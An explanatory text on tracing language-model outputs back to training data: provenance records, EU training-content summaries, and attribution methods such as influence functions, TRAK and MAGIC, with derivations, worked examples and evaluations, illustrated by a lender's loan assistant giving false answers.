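In a datasheet, the makers of a dataset explain why they collected the data, where it came from, how they cleaned it and what it is unsuitable for. A line saying that the oldest conversations predate the early repayment fee could have prevented the lender's problem. But a datasheet's accuracy depends on its authors' knowledge and honesty, and nothing links it to the file the firm actually used.

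A hash, a short code that a program computes from a file's contents, can provide that tie. Changing a single letter in the file changes the code. If the firm records the hash on the day of training, anyone can check years later whether a file is the same one. A match doesn't show the lender whether the contents are accurate, or prove that the training run used that file.

Machine-readable metadata formats such as Croissant put the main facts from a datasheet, such as source, licence and version, into fixed fields that software can search. With this metadata, the lender could find every dataset containing conversations from the no-fee years in seconds, if somebody had entered the dates correctly. A bill of materials similarly lists a finished model's base model, datasets and software. It is most useful when a component turns out to be faulty, because the developer can then find every product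 that contains it. The list doesn't show how much a component affected any answer, and readers cannot tell what the developer left out.

Developers can also sign a model by using a secret key to create a signature for its parameter file. Anyone who downloads the file can then use the matching public key to check that it came from the key's holder and hasn't been altered. Signing Grok's parameters would not have exposed the 14 May change to its system prompt, because the prompt is separate from the parameters. Signing also doesn't help a lender that rents its model over the internet, because the lender never receives the file.

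Checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals during training, can show when a behaviour first appeared. If the developer also saved the order of the training examples, it can look up what the model processed just before. Pythia, a family of open models built for research, has checkpoints every 1,000 steps for most of its training. Each interval covers about a million passages, so finding the right interval still leaves a great deal to read. The behaviour may also have been building up long before anyone could measure it.

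Training order can also help show whether one model descends from another. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) explains a test that Potts and colleagues published in 2025. A language model keeps faint traces of its training examples, with fainter traces of early examples than of later ones. The tester checks whether the second model tends to assign higher probabilities to examples that came later in the first model's training. A correlation between training order and probability indicates descent, even after fine-tuning, and one version of the test needs only text written by the second model. The test can establish which base model is inside a product, but not which training documents led to a particular answer.

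In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built the record into the model itself. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets, presenting each example both as an ordinary question and answer and with a special marker before the question and a tag naming the dataset after the answer. Developers could later add the marker to any question and get a tag with the reply. On new questions from the same five datasets, both models gave the right tag about 96% of the time.

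That figure is weaker evidence of causation than it appears. A separate small model, trained only to sort answers by dataset, scored about 98% without access to the larger models' parameters, so resemblance alone can produce a high score. Mo and colleagues reply that their models kept working when answers were reduced to single letters, while the outside methods' accuracy fell sharply, so their models evidently use more than style. But a correct tag doesn't establish that removing the dataset would change the answer, which is what the lender's retraining test measured.

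### What outsiders can see

The lender could ask its fine-tuning firm, but customers, journalists and most researchers depend on what developers publish, which includes very little about training data. Wan and colleagues gave the 13 companies in their 2025 transparency index an average score of 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The scores are not strictly comparable, because 55 of the 100 criteria were new and others were stricter, but some companies had also stopped publishing facts they used to disclose.

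Some of the worst results were for training data. Five criteria covered the data's size, languages, subject areas and availability to outsiders, and whether it was described well enough for someone to replicate it. Companies met 15% of these on average, and eight of the 13 met none. They scored 31% on explaining how they acquired data, but only IBM named the sources it had licensed. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure, but IBM met every criterion on data and computing resources, so the other companies' secrecy is at least partly a choice.

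Even a downloadable model may come without an adequate account of its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal questions to providers on 24 August.

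The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires providers to name their main public datasets, describe their other sources, and list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content scraped. Providers need not identify individual works or give the exact mix of sources, and they report the quantity of data only within three broad ranges. They also need not cover documents that a system retrieves while answering. A lender could therefore learn from a fully compliant summary that its provider had scraped a certain financial advice site, but not whether the training data included a particular page on early repayment.

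The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most providers mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without specifying which version they used. Since the archive changes with every collection, readers cannot work out which pages a model was trained on. None of the providers listed the sites they crawled themselves, although the summary template asks for them. Some wrote only that they "may" filter illegal content.

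The number of summaries has since doubled. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list, includes 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but for which the researchers could find none. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a C and a D+. Apertus, a Swiss public model, has an A and an A+. These grades largely reflect whether authors and publishers could use the summary to enforce their rights, so a good grade doesn't mean that anyone could use the summary to trace an answer. Several of IBM's newer Granite models are among those missing summaries, so a company's record on one model may not carry over to the next.

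### Where the chain breaks

The first gap in the records appears where one company builds on another's model. Only seven of the 13 companies in Wan and colleagues' index disclosed which models theirs were derived from. Under the Commission's rules, a company that changes a model enough to become the provider of the result must name the original model but describe only the data it added. Anyone tracing a fault must then find the original model's summary, which may be among the 46 that AIAL could not locate. The test based on training order can reveal a concealed base model, but only if the base model's developer saved that order and is willing to run the test or share the order.

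The trail also breaks when firms delete data, often for good reasons. The lender's old conversations contain people's names, debts and incomes, and privacy law may require the lender to erase them once it no longer needs them. If it had erased them after fine-tuning, it could not have run the retraining test. It would still have the hash, which can confirm that a recovered copy is genuine but cannot recreate a lost one. Keeping a version without the personal details is a reasonable compromise, although a model trained on the edited text may behave differently. Public datasets disappear too, and AIAL found that providers rarely explain what they do when a source they used is taken down after a copyright complaint.

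Training text written by other models is even harder to trace, because one model's output becomes another's training data. The Commission asks providers to name the general-purpose models that produced such text if those models are on the market, and otherwise to give some information about the models they used. It does not ask for the instructions used to produce each text. In reinforcement learning, a developer may discard the model's practice answers as soon as a program has scored them.

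The lender's error would have been harder to trace if the firm had thought the old conversations too few and asked a model to write 10,000 more in the same style. Some of the generated conversations would also have included the claim that early repayment was free. They would have carried the date the firm generated them, long after the fee was introduced, so a search for conversations from the no-fee years would have missed them all.

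## How is the influence of a training example measured?

The influence of a training example is how much an output or behaviour would change if someone removed the example or gave it a different weight. The fine-tuning firm retrained the model without the old conversations and found that they had caused most of the loan assistant's false answers, but it still didn't know which conversations mattered most. The direct way to find out is leave-one-out retraining, which means training again without one example, comparing the two models, and repeating this for every other example.

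Training data attribution methods score training examples by their contribution to a model's output or behaviour. Most of them estimate how the model would change if it were retrained with one example removed (leave-one-out retraining), which avoids the retraining itself.

### What leave-one-out retraining costs

Suppose the firm's fine-tuning set holds 20,000 conversations and one training run takes two hours. Retraining the model once without each conversation would take 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years on one machine. With a hundred machines, it would take under three weeks. The test is infeasible for pretraining, because a corpus of a billion documents would require a billion runs, each enormously expensive.

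Random variation between training runs increases the computation needed. Training usually starts from random parameters and uses the examples in a random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. If the rate of false answers varies by two or three points between such runs, comparing two runs won't reveal the effect of a conversation that shifts the rate by a tenth of a point. Averaging over many repeated runs would reveal it, but would multiply the computation again.

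*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) proposes fixing the starting parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice, so that two training runs differ only in the examples removed. The result then describes one particular model rather than the average of all the models the firm might have trained. This suits a user's complaint, which is about the model that gave the answer.

Removing an example is also only one of the changes a developer could make. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish it from giving an example slightly more weight and from replacing one mixture of data with another. They warn that an estimate for one change does not justify another. The firm's test did not show what would happen if the firm halved the weight of the old conversations or replaced them with newer ones.

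### Deriving the influence function

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) traces the main shortcut, the influence function, to 1974 work in statistics, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted to deep learning in 2017. The function uses only the finished model to estimate the effect of removing a training example, in four steps.

The model's parameters are θ, and ℓ(z_i) is its loss on the i-th of n training examples. Training adjusts θ to minimize the average loss. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero, because otherwise a small change in θ would lower the loss further.

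Each example contributes (1/n)ℓ(z_i) to the average. Deleting example i removes that term, so the gradient at the old parameters changes from zero to −(1/n)∇ℓ(z_i), where ∇ means "gradient of". The parameters then have to move until the gradient is zero again.

How far they move depends on the curvature of the loss. The Hessian, H, is a square table that records how quickly each entry of the average loss's gradient changes as each parameter changes. If the parameters move by a small amount Δ, the gradient changes by about HΔ. This change has to cancel −(1/n)∇ℓ(z_i), which gives

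Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z_i)

The inverse, H⁻¹, undoes H as division undoes multiplication. Removing an example moves the parameters little where the loss curves steeply, because the other examples hold them in place, and further where the loss is nearly flat.

The last step converts the movement of the parameters into a change in behaviour. Let f be any number that describes the behaviour, such as the model's loss on the sentence "You can repay early without a charge". Multiplying the gradient of f by Δ gives

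change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z_i)

A positive result means the loss on the false sentence would rise without conversation i, so the conversation made the sentence more likely. Some papers report the effect of adding weight to an example instead of removing it, which reverses the sign. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a true minimum, which is usually not the case for deep networks.

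### An example with five numbers

A simple case is a model with one parameter, θ, and five training examples: 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The loss on an example x is ½(θ − x)², half the squared distance between the parameter and the example. The mean of the examples has the lowest average loss, so training gives θ = 4.

The gradient of the loss on x is θ − x, so for the 10 it is 4 − 10 = −6. The Hessian has a single entry, 1, because this gradient rises by 1 when θ rises by 1. The formula therefore predicts that removing the 10 will change the fit by (1/5) × 1 × (−6) = −1.2. The actual change is −1.5, because the mean of the remaining numbers, 1, 2, 3 and 4, is 2.5.

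| Number removed | Predicted change in the fit | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | +0.75 |
| 2 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| 3 | +0.2 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.2 | −1.5 |

The predictions are too small because the formula takes its gradient and curvature from the original fit, and removing an example changes both. Each of the five numbers supplies a fifth of the curvature, which limits how far θ moves. Removing the 10 leaves four-fifths of the curvature, so the true change is −1.2 divided by 0.8, or −1.5. For a mean of n numbers, the true change is n/(n − 1) times the predicted one, which makes it 25% larger with five numbers and about 0.1% larger with a thousand.

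Removing several examples at once makes the error bigger. The predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of the individual predictions, which for the 4 and the 10 is 0 − 1.2 = −1.2. Removing both actually lowers the mean from 4 to 2, a change of −2. The 4 has no influence by itself because it equals the original mean, but once the 10 is gone, it pulls the mean up.

The final multiplication can introduce its own error because it replaces a curve with a straight line, which works only if the parameters move a short way. Suppose the behaviour of interest is the loss on a new example, 3. At θ = 4 that loss is 0.5 and its gradient is 1, so the formula predicts a change of −1.2 and a new loss of −0.7. This is impossible because the loss is a squared distance, which cannot be negative. The true loss after the removal is 0.125.

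### Coping with the Hessian

For a real model, the Hessian is too big to store, let alone invert. With a billion parameters, it has a billion rows and a billion columns, and at two bytes per entry it would fill two million terabytes.

TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates influence by comparing gradients. When a training program takes a step on one example, it moves the parameters against that example's gradient. This also lowers the loss on another text if the two gradients point in similar directions, and raises it if they point in opposite ones. The dot product measures this similarity by multiplying the gradients entry by entry and adding the results. For the gradients (2, −1) and (3, 1), it is 6 − 1 = 5, so a step on either text would lower the loss on the other. TracIn adds up these products across checkpoints saved during training. *Learning to Weight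 Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025) explains that a common simplification uses a single checkpoint.

A plain dot product treats all parameters alike. Li and colleagues found that, in an image generator, gradients from some layers gave much better scores than those from others, and that different layers were best for tracing a picture's subject, style and background. They therefore learned a weight for each group of parameters. Since they had no correct answers to use, they treated the examples that an existing method ranked highest as correct, which could reinforce that method's mistakes.

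K-FAC uses an approximation of the Hessian. In a layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, the gradient for one token is the product of two short lists, the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. K-FAC stores how the inputs vary together in one table and how the output gradients vary together in another, then combines the two to approximate that layer's part of the Hessian. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its part of the exact Hessian would have about 280 trillion entries, compared with 34 million in the two tables combined.

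EK-FAC refines the combined table with one more pass through the training data. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues used it to compute influence functions for language models with billions of parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues describe this as the first application at that scale, but they saw no clear benefit from the extra pass in their own experiments and used plain K-FAC.

TRAK, also from 2023, compresses the gradients before comparing them. It multiplies each gradient by a table of random numbers, which reduces billions of entries to perhaps a few thousand while roughly preserving the dot products. With 4,096 entries left, the correction for curvature needs only a table of 17 million numbers, which a computer can invert quickly. TRAK estimates this table from the compressed gradients of the training examples, and can average its scores over several models to reduce noise. A later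 method, TrackStar, also scales the gradients to the same magnitude, so that a few examples with very large gradients don't rank highest for every output.

### Dividing credit among examples

Leave-one-out retraining gives misleading results for duplicates, for the same reason that changing one input at a time can mislead. If two conversations state that early repayment is free, and either is enough to teach the model the error, removing just one leaves the error in place, so each gets a score of zero.

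Data Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed in 2019, uses a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. If examples are added to the training set one by one, each addition may change the model's behaviour. An example's Shapley value is the average change it makes over every possible order. If two examples are duplicates, only the first one added makes a change, so on average each gets half the credit.

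Calculating exact Data Shapley values requires training a model on every possible subset of the data, and just 20 examples have 1,048,576 subsets. Researchers can sample the subsets, but Li and colleagues point out that this still requires training too many models to be practical at realistic sizes. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) describes In-Run Data Shapley, a version that needs less computation because it replaces the repeated training with a gradient-based approximation.

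Shapley values are better suited to paying data suppliers than to repairing models. When two training examples are duplicates, each gets half the credit. This is a fair way to divide payment, but an engineer who tries to fix a fault by deleting only one of them will see no improvement.

### Following the whole training run

The methods that approximate the Hessian rely on a finished model. Unrolled methods instead work through the steps that produced it. They give every training example a weight, normally 1, by which the training program multiplies the example's loss. Deleting an example means changing its weight to 0. MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, calculates how quickly the model's behaviour changes with each weight:

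predicted change from removing an example = −(rate of change for its weight)

A program obtains these rates by working backwards from the finished model. It calculates how the behaviour depends on the parameters just before the last training step, and how much each example in that step contributed. It repeats this for each earlier step, back to the beginning, and adds up each example's contributions. The program needs the model's state at every step, but storing all these states would take too much space. *GUILD* (2026), a paper on imitation learning, explains that the underlying algorithm, REPLAY, saves only some checkpoints and recomputes the states between them.

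MAGIC does not require a Hessian or a model that is at a minimum. Ilyas and Engstrom call its scores the exact influence function, but the scores are rates of change and can still differ from the actual effect of removing an example. In the example with five numbers, the rate for the 10 is 1.2, so MAGIC would also predict a fall of 1.2, while the actual fall is 1.5.

The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights have small and steady effects. Many standard procedures are not, and adapting them can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often avoid this problem by starting the calculation a few hundred steps into training, but the calculation then omits what the model learned from examples before that point.

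Each calculation takes three to five times as long as training the model, and it scores all the training examples for only one output. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, use the fact that a single calculation can also cover a weighted sum of outputs. The fine-tuning firm could add up the losses on all 40 false answers and trace the total in six to ten hours, given its two-hour training runs. It would learn which conversations contributed most to the 40 answers together, but not which conversations contributed to each answer.

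### Nudging the model towards and away from an output

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces DABGO, a method that reverses the procedure by training on the output and measuring the effect on the training examples. The researchers make two copies of the model that generated the output. They give one copy ten small training steps that make the output more likely, and the other ten steps that make it less likely. They then measure the loss on every training example under both copies. The bigger the difference between the two losses, the higher the example's score.

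The influence formula gives some reason to expect this to work. If f is the loss on the output, swapping the output and the training example doesn't change the result. So for small changes, the examples that most affect an output are also the ones most affected by training on that output. But DABGO ignores the direction of the difference, so it can give a high score to an example that made the output less likely, and deleting that example would make the fault worse.

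Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on small models built like GPT-2, a language model from 2019. For each generated text, they trained the model for one step on the examples each method ranked highest, then measured how much the text's probability changed in either direction. With ten examples and a model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, DABGO's choices changed the probability by 78% on average, compared with 57% for BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, and 9% for TrackStar, about the same as random examples. With only the top example, BM25's choice changed the probability most.

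This test may favour DABGO because both take training steps and measure changes in either direction. Retraining is a more independent check. Berdoz and colleagues deleted the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked passages from a collection of books and trained new models. The loss on the generated texts rose more after deletions based on DABGO's rankings than after those based on the rankings of three other methods. This is encouraging, but the check covered only four texts.

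### What each method needs

The methods differ in what a developer must have kept and in where the costs arise.

| Method | What the developer must have kept | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Training examples, checkpoints | One gradient per example at each checkpoint |
| EK-FAC | Training examples, finished model | Two passes over the data to estimate curvature, then one gradient per example |
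| TRAK | Training examples, one or more trained models | One gradient per example for each model, and little more for each new output |
| Data Shapley | Training examples, full training procedure | Many complete training runs |
| MAGIC | Training examples, their order and all other random choices | Three to five times the cost of training, for every output |
| DABGO | Training examples, finished model | One pass over the data to estimate curvature, then two loss calculations per example for every output |

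The fastest method therefore depends on the number of outputs. For a single output of a small image classifier, Ilyas and Engstrom report that MAGIC took 15 minutes on one processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. For thousands of outputs, TRAK and EK-FAC are faster because they do most of their computation only once.

All six methods require the training examples, and all but Data Shapley also require the model's parameters. A lender that rents its model therefore has to ask the provider or the fine-tuning firm to run the methods and then decide whether to trust the scores.

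### Checking predictions by retraining

The usual test of attribution scores is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). A researcher draws perhaps 300 random subsets of the training set, each missing 1% of the examples, and trains a model on each. The researcher then predicts each model's loss on a given output by adding up the attribution scores of the missing examples. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted losses and the true ones. It is 1 if both put the models in the same order, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

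Ilyas and Engstrom report an LDS of 0.96 for MAGIC on an image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's scores fell when the researchers removed up to 20% of the data, as expected from a straight-line approximation.

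A high LDS means a method gets the order of its predictions right, though their sizes may be wrong. The predictions for the five numbers would have a perfect LDS, even though all the non-zero ones are too small. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the TRAK and EK-FAC predictions before they could plot them on the same graph as the true losses.

Chen and colleagues show how much accuracy researchers lose by running fewer calculations. They traced 500 outputs each from an image classifier and from a language model with 92 million parameters that they had fine-tuned on simple stories. With one MAGIC calculation per output, the LDS was 0.91 for the images and 0.995 for the stories. With 50 calculations for the 500 outputs, their best method scored 0.34 and 0.39, and with 100 it scored 0.45 and 0.55. These were the best results of any practical method using that many calculations, but a correlation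 of 0.39 is too weak a basis for a firm to delete data or blame a supplier.

They also found that which method does best depends on the test. Another of their methods reproduced the full table of MAGIC scores for the images with an error of 16% after 100 calculations, but its LDS was only 0.34. The LDS counts every output equally, whereas the error in the table depends mainly on the outputs with the largest scores.

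A method could also do well on average in tests with random removals without ranking the most damaging conversation first. If 5,000 of the firm's 20,000 conversations are old, every random 1% removed contains about 50 old ones, and any single conversation is missing from only three of the 300 subsets. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining is closer to what an engineer would do.

### Tests with known sources

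Researchers can also plant facts in the training data and check whether a method identifies the documents that taught them. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as made-up functions that always return the same value. The model could have learned these facts only from the documents the researchers wrote. For a fact taught by N documents, they counted how many of those documents appeared among the N highest-ranked.

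When the model learned each fact from one document, TRAK found that document about 90% of the time. When the model learned each fact from 50 documents, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them, and EK-FAC's rate fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions reduced TRAK's rate to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout, because the invented names appeared in both the questions and the right documents.

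Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss function. The gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Once the model has learned a fact and gives it a probability of 0.99, the factor is 0.01, so the words it learned the fact from contribute almost nothing to the score. Averaging over a whole document dilutes their contribution further, because most of the other words are irrelevant. The researchers switched to a loss without this factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting, these two changes raised the success rate of a simple dot product from 1% to 100%.

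The researchers designed that test themselves, so such a large improvement needs checking on another test. They used an existing set of factual questions, removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining. When they removed the most documents, the new loss increased the resulting drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. With both changes, the drop for EK-FAC grew from 30% to 46%. The new loss helped on both tests, but counting only the top tokens made little difference on the second. Anyone investigating a real fault would also have to choose the number of tokens without knowing the right answer.

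Sindlinger and colleagues tested pretraining, though with small models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. For each grammatical pattern or fact, they trained one model on all the data and another with the relevant sentences removed. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the removed sentences had evidently mattered for those. They then counted how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences were among those removed.

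The results varied widely. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%, except with BM25, which reached 100%. For facts, it was at most 35%. K-FAC was the most consistent method, and the plain comparison of gradients was the weakest.

The low figure for facts doesn't necessarily mean that the methods failed. With K-FAC and a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connected, such as Paris without France. Many mentions of Paris may make a model more likely to answer "Paris". But 22% were fragments without a full verb, such as a place and a date. The researchers blame these on scaling all gradients to the same length, which keeps large gradients from dominating but gives too much weight to a single name in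 a very short text.

### Tests by usefulness

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, argue that even the LDS takes too much compute for large models, because it requires hundreds of training runs. Their benchmark instead measures how useful influence scores are for three tasks: selecting good training data, finding toxic or biased examples, and finding the evidence for a factual statement. For the second task, they hide fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. The methods did substantially worse in a harder version, where the harmless set includes safe replies to unsafe requests.

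No method was best on every task. On some tasks, simpler alternatives, such as using a language model to classify the examples, did as well as attribution or better. Such a classifier has no information about how the model under test learned, and can only recognise unsafe text. Success on these tasks is therefore good evidence that a method can help clean a dataset, but weak evidence that it can identify what caused an output.

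### How far the methods agree

The choice of method would matter less if different methods gave similar scores. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) compared 12 methods from four families. The first uses gradients, the second uses the model's internal activity, the third compares texts using a separate model that turns them into lists of numbers, and the fourth counts shared words. The researchers fine-tuned seven language models on five datasets each and had every method score 1,000 documents per model.

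They then tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. The predictions were consistently right more than 75% of the time only when both methods belonged to the same family. Between families, the only pairs to exceed 65% combined a word-counting method with one based on text comparison. Rankings from gradients had almost no correlation with rankings from text comparison. The pattern was similar across models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one experiment.

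Two methods from the same family can agree less than they seem to. Plain gradients and a method with a Hessian correction produced full rankings with negligible correlation, although the results of each predicted the other's pairwise choices well. Schoenegger and Roth fitted these predictions separately for each output, and a fitted prediction can succeed even if the two methods rank documents in reverse order. Two methods can therefore predict each other well and still put different documents at the top of the list.

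The comparison did not include retraining, so it cannot show which family is right. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their preferred claim about the data, even after other methods failed to support it. Suppose the fine-tuning firm had mixed its own examples with the lender's old conversations. It could run a dozen methods and show the lender only the one that ranked the lender's conversations highest. The lender can protect itself by agreeing on a method with the firm before either sees any scores, and by asking the firm to delete the highest-ranked examples, retrain, and count the false answers again.

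## Why is tracing so hard in deep learning?

Suppose the fine-tuning firm deletes the conversations that an attribution method ranks highest, retrains the model, and still gets as many false answers as before. The method may have ranked the wrong conversations highest, or so many conversations may have contained the same error that no single one made much difference. A more accurate method would correct the ranking in the first case, but in the second it still couldn't trace the false answers to a single conversation.

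### Losses with more than one minimum

The influence function assumes that the loss is convex, or shaped like a bowl, and that training has reached the bottom. Training on such a loss ends at the same point wherever it starts.

The loss of a deep network has many valleys, some with long, nearly flat floors along which the parameters can move without changing the loss. The formula divides by the curvature, which is zero in a flat direction. Training from scratch without the example may also end in another valley, far from where the formula predicts.

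Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how well influence functions predict the effect of removing a single training example from the data for networks of increasing size. They compared each prediction with the actual effect of removing the example and training further. For a tiny network that classifies iris flowers, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss more bowl-shaped, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. In one test on handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with roughly ten thousand times as many.

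Basu and colleagues ran their largest test on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs. For two test images, the predicted effects of removing each of the 50 photographs ranked most influential had a correlation below 0.15 with the actual effects. But the measurements of the actual effects were unreliable. To save computation, the researchers trained the finished model for two more passes over the data without the photograph, instead of retraining from scratch. When they ran the same two passes with every photograph included, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68, so the extra training alone could outweigh the effect of a missing photograph. They doubted that removing one image in 1.2 million could noticeably change a model, and suggested measuring the effect of removing groups of images instead.

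### Accurate answers to a different question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, disputed the claim that influence functions are fragile. They divided the mismatch between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Three arise because the two methods measure different things, and only two are calculation errors.

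| Source of mismatch | What happens | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start | The estimate starts from the finished model, while retraining starts from the original starting parameters and may reach another minimum | Different question |
| Proximity | A correction called damping keeps the estimate close to the finished parameters | Different question |
| Unfinished training | Retraining also continues learning from all the other examples | Different question |
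| Linearisation | The estimate replaces a curve with a straight line | Error |
| Solver | The estimate uses an approximate inverse of the Hessian | Error |

Damping is a small number, λ, that researchers choose and add to the curvature in every direction so that the formula never divides by zero. It has little effect where the loss curves sharply, but the result depends mostly on λ where the loss is nearly flat. With λ = 0.001, the predicted movement shrinks by 0.1% where the curvature is 1, and to an eleventh of its undamped size where the curvature is 0.0001.

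For a deep network, the estimate approximates the parameters that minimise this total:

(change in predictions on the training data) − (1/n) × (loss on the example) + (λ/2) × (distance from the finished parameters)²

The middle term rewards higher loss on the chosen example, and the other two penalise any other change to the model. Bae and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), after the Bregman divergence, which measures the change in predictions.

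"If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?" tested influence estimates by removing 20 randomly chosen handwritten digits, one at a time, from the training data of several networks. It compared the estimates with retraining from scratch and with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which measures the effect of removing an example while keeping the network close to its trained state. For a simple network, the estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with retraining and 0.98 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, a deeper network, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.81. In a small language model, unfinished training contributed most to the mismatch between the estimates and retraining.

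This reply is a convincing defence of the mathematics. It also explains the ImageNet result, since the effect of two extra passes of training mostly reflected unfinished learning. The PBRF can help an engineer find mislabelled examples, and Grosse and colleagues adopted it as their target for large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

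The PBRF is less helpful to a customer with a complaint, who wants to know whether the assistant would have misled her if the firm had never trained it on a certain conversation. The PBRF describes a finished model adjusted to do worse on that conversation while keeping nearly everything else it learned. A firm could calculate this correctly and still be wrong about what would have happened without the conversation.

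Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several language-model tasks and found that the method did poorly in most settings. They attribute this partly to approximation errors and uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, but their most basic objection is that a change in parameters does not necessarily correspond to a change in behaviour. If so, even a perfect estimate of how the parameters would change might not identify which training conversation caused a false answer.

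### Variation between training runs

Retraining avoids these approximations but adds random noise. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, compared this noise with the effect of removing one image. They used training sets of only 150 digits or 500 photographs so they could check every training image against every test image. Even in such small sets, where one image should matter most, variation between runs often exceeded the effect of removing an image.

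The p-value, which is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one measured if the true effect were zero, depended on the source of the randomness. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. With the digits, it averaged 0.03 when only the order of the images varied and 0.33 when the starting parameters varied. With the photographs, the averages were 0.49 and 0.69. A few pairs of training and test images showed a stable effect, and Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attribution only for such pairs.

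Suppose the loan assistant's rate of false answers has a standard deviation of two percentage points between runs, and one conversation changes the rate by a tenth of a point. The fine-tuning firm would need 3,200 runs with the conversation and 3,200 without it for the change to be twice its standard error. At two hours per run, testing that one conversation out of 20,000 would occupy one machine for almost a year and a half.

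Removing many examples at once produces a larger effect, but randomness in training may still obscure it. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, retrained models on random subsets of the training data. For an image classifier, randomness in training produced 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of subset. For two small language models, it produced 0.19 and 0.39 times as much.

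Noise also makes attribution methods look worse than they are on the standard retraining test, the linear datamodeling score. By Vary and colleagues' formula, a method that predicted every average effect perfectly would correlate at only 1/√(1 + 3.43), or 0.48, with single runs of the image classifier. Averaging five runs for each subset would raise this to 0.77. They therefore estimate the noise from two runs per subset and correct for it, which reproduces the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings. Some low scores in earlier tests may reflect noisy measurements rather than bad methods.

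Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the noise by fixing every random choice. This suits a complaint about one model, but it is less useful for deciding what to leave out of the next model's training data, because a conversation that mattered with one set of random choices may not matter with another.

### Trillions of tokens and several stages

Tracing outputs to pretraining data is also hard because it can take a great deal of computation and storage. Pretraining usually computes a gradient for each passage only once, so a method that needs every passage's gradient in the finished model takes about as much computation as training the model again. A corpus of a trillion tokens, split into passages of 1,000 tokens, would produce a billion gradients. For a model with a billion parameters, they would fill about two million terabytes at two bytes per number. Compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers reduces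 the total to about eight terabytes, which is easy to store, but the method still has to compute every gradient first.

Better software only partly solves this problem. The *dattri-LLM* (2026) library is on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest earlier libraries, but a tenfold increase in corpus size more than cancels that speedup.

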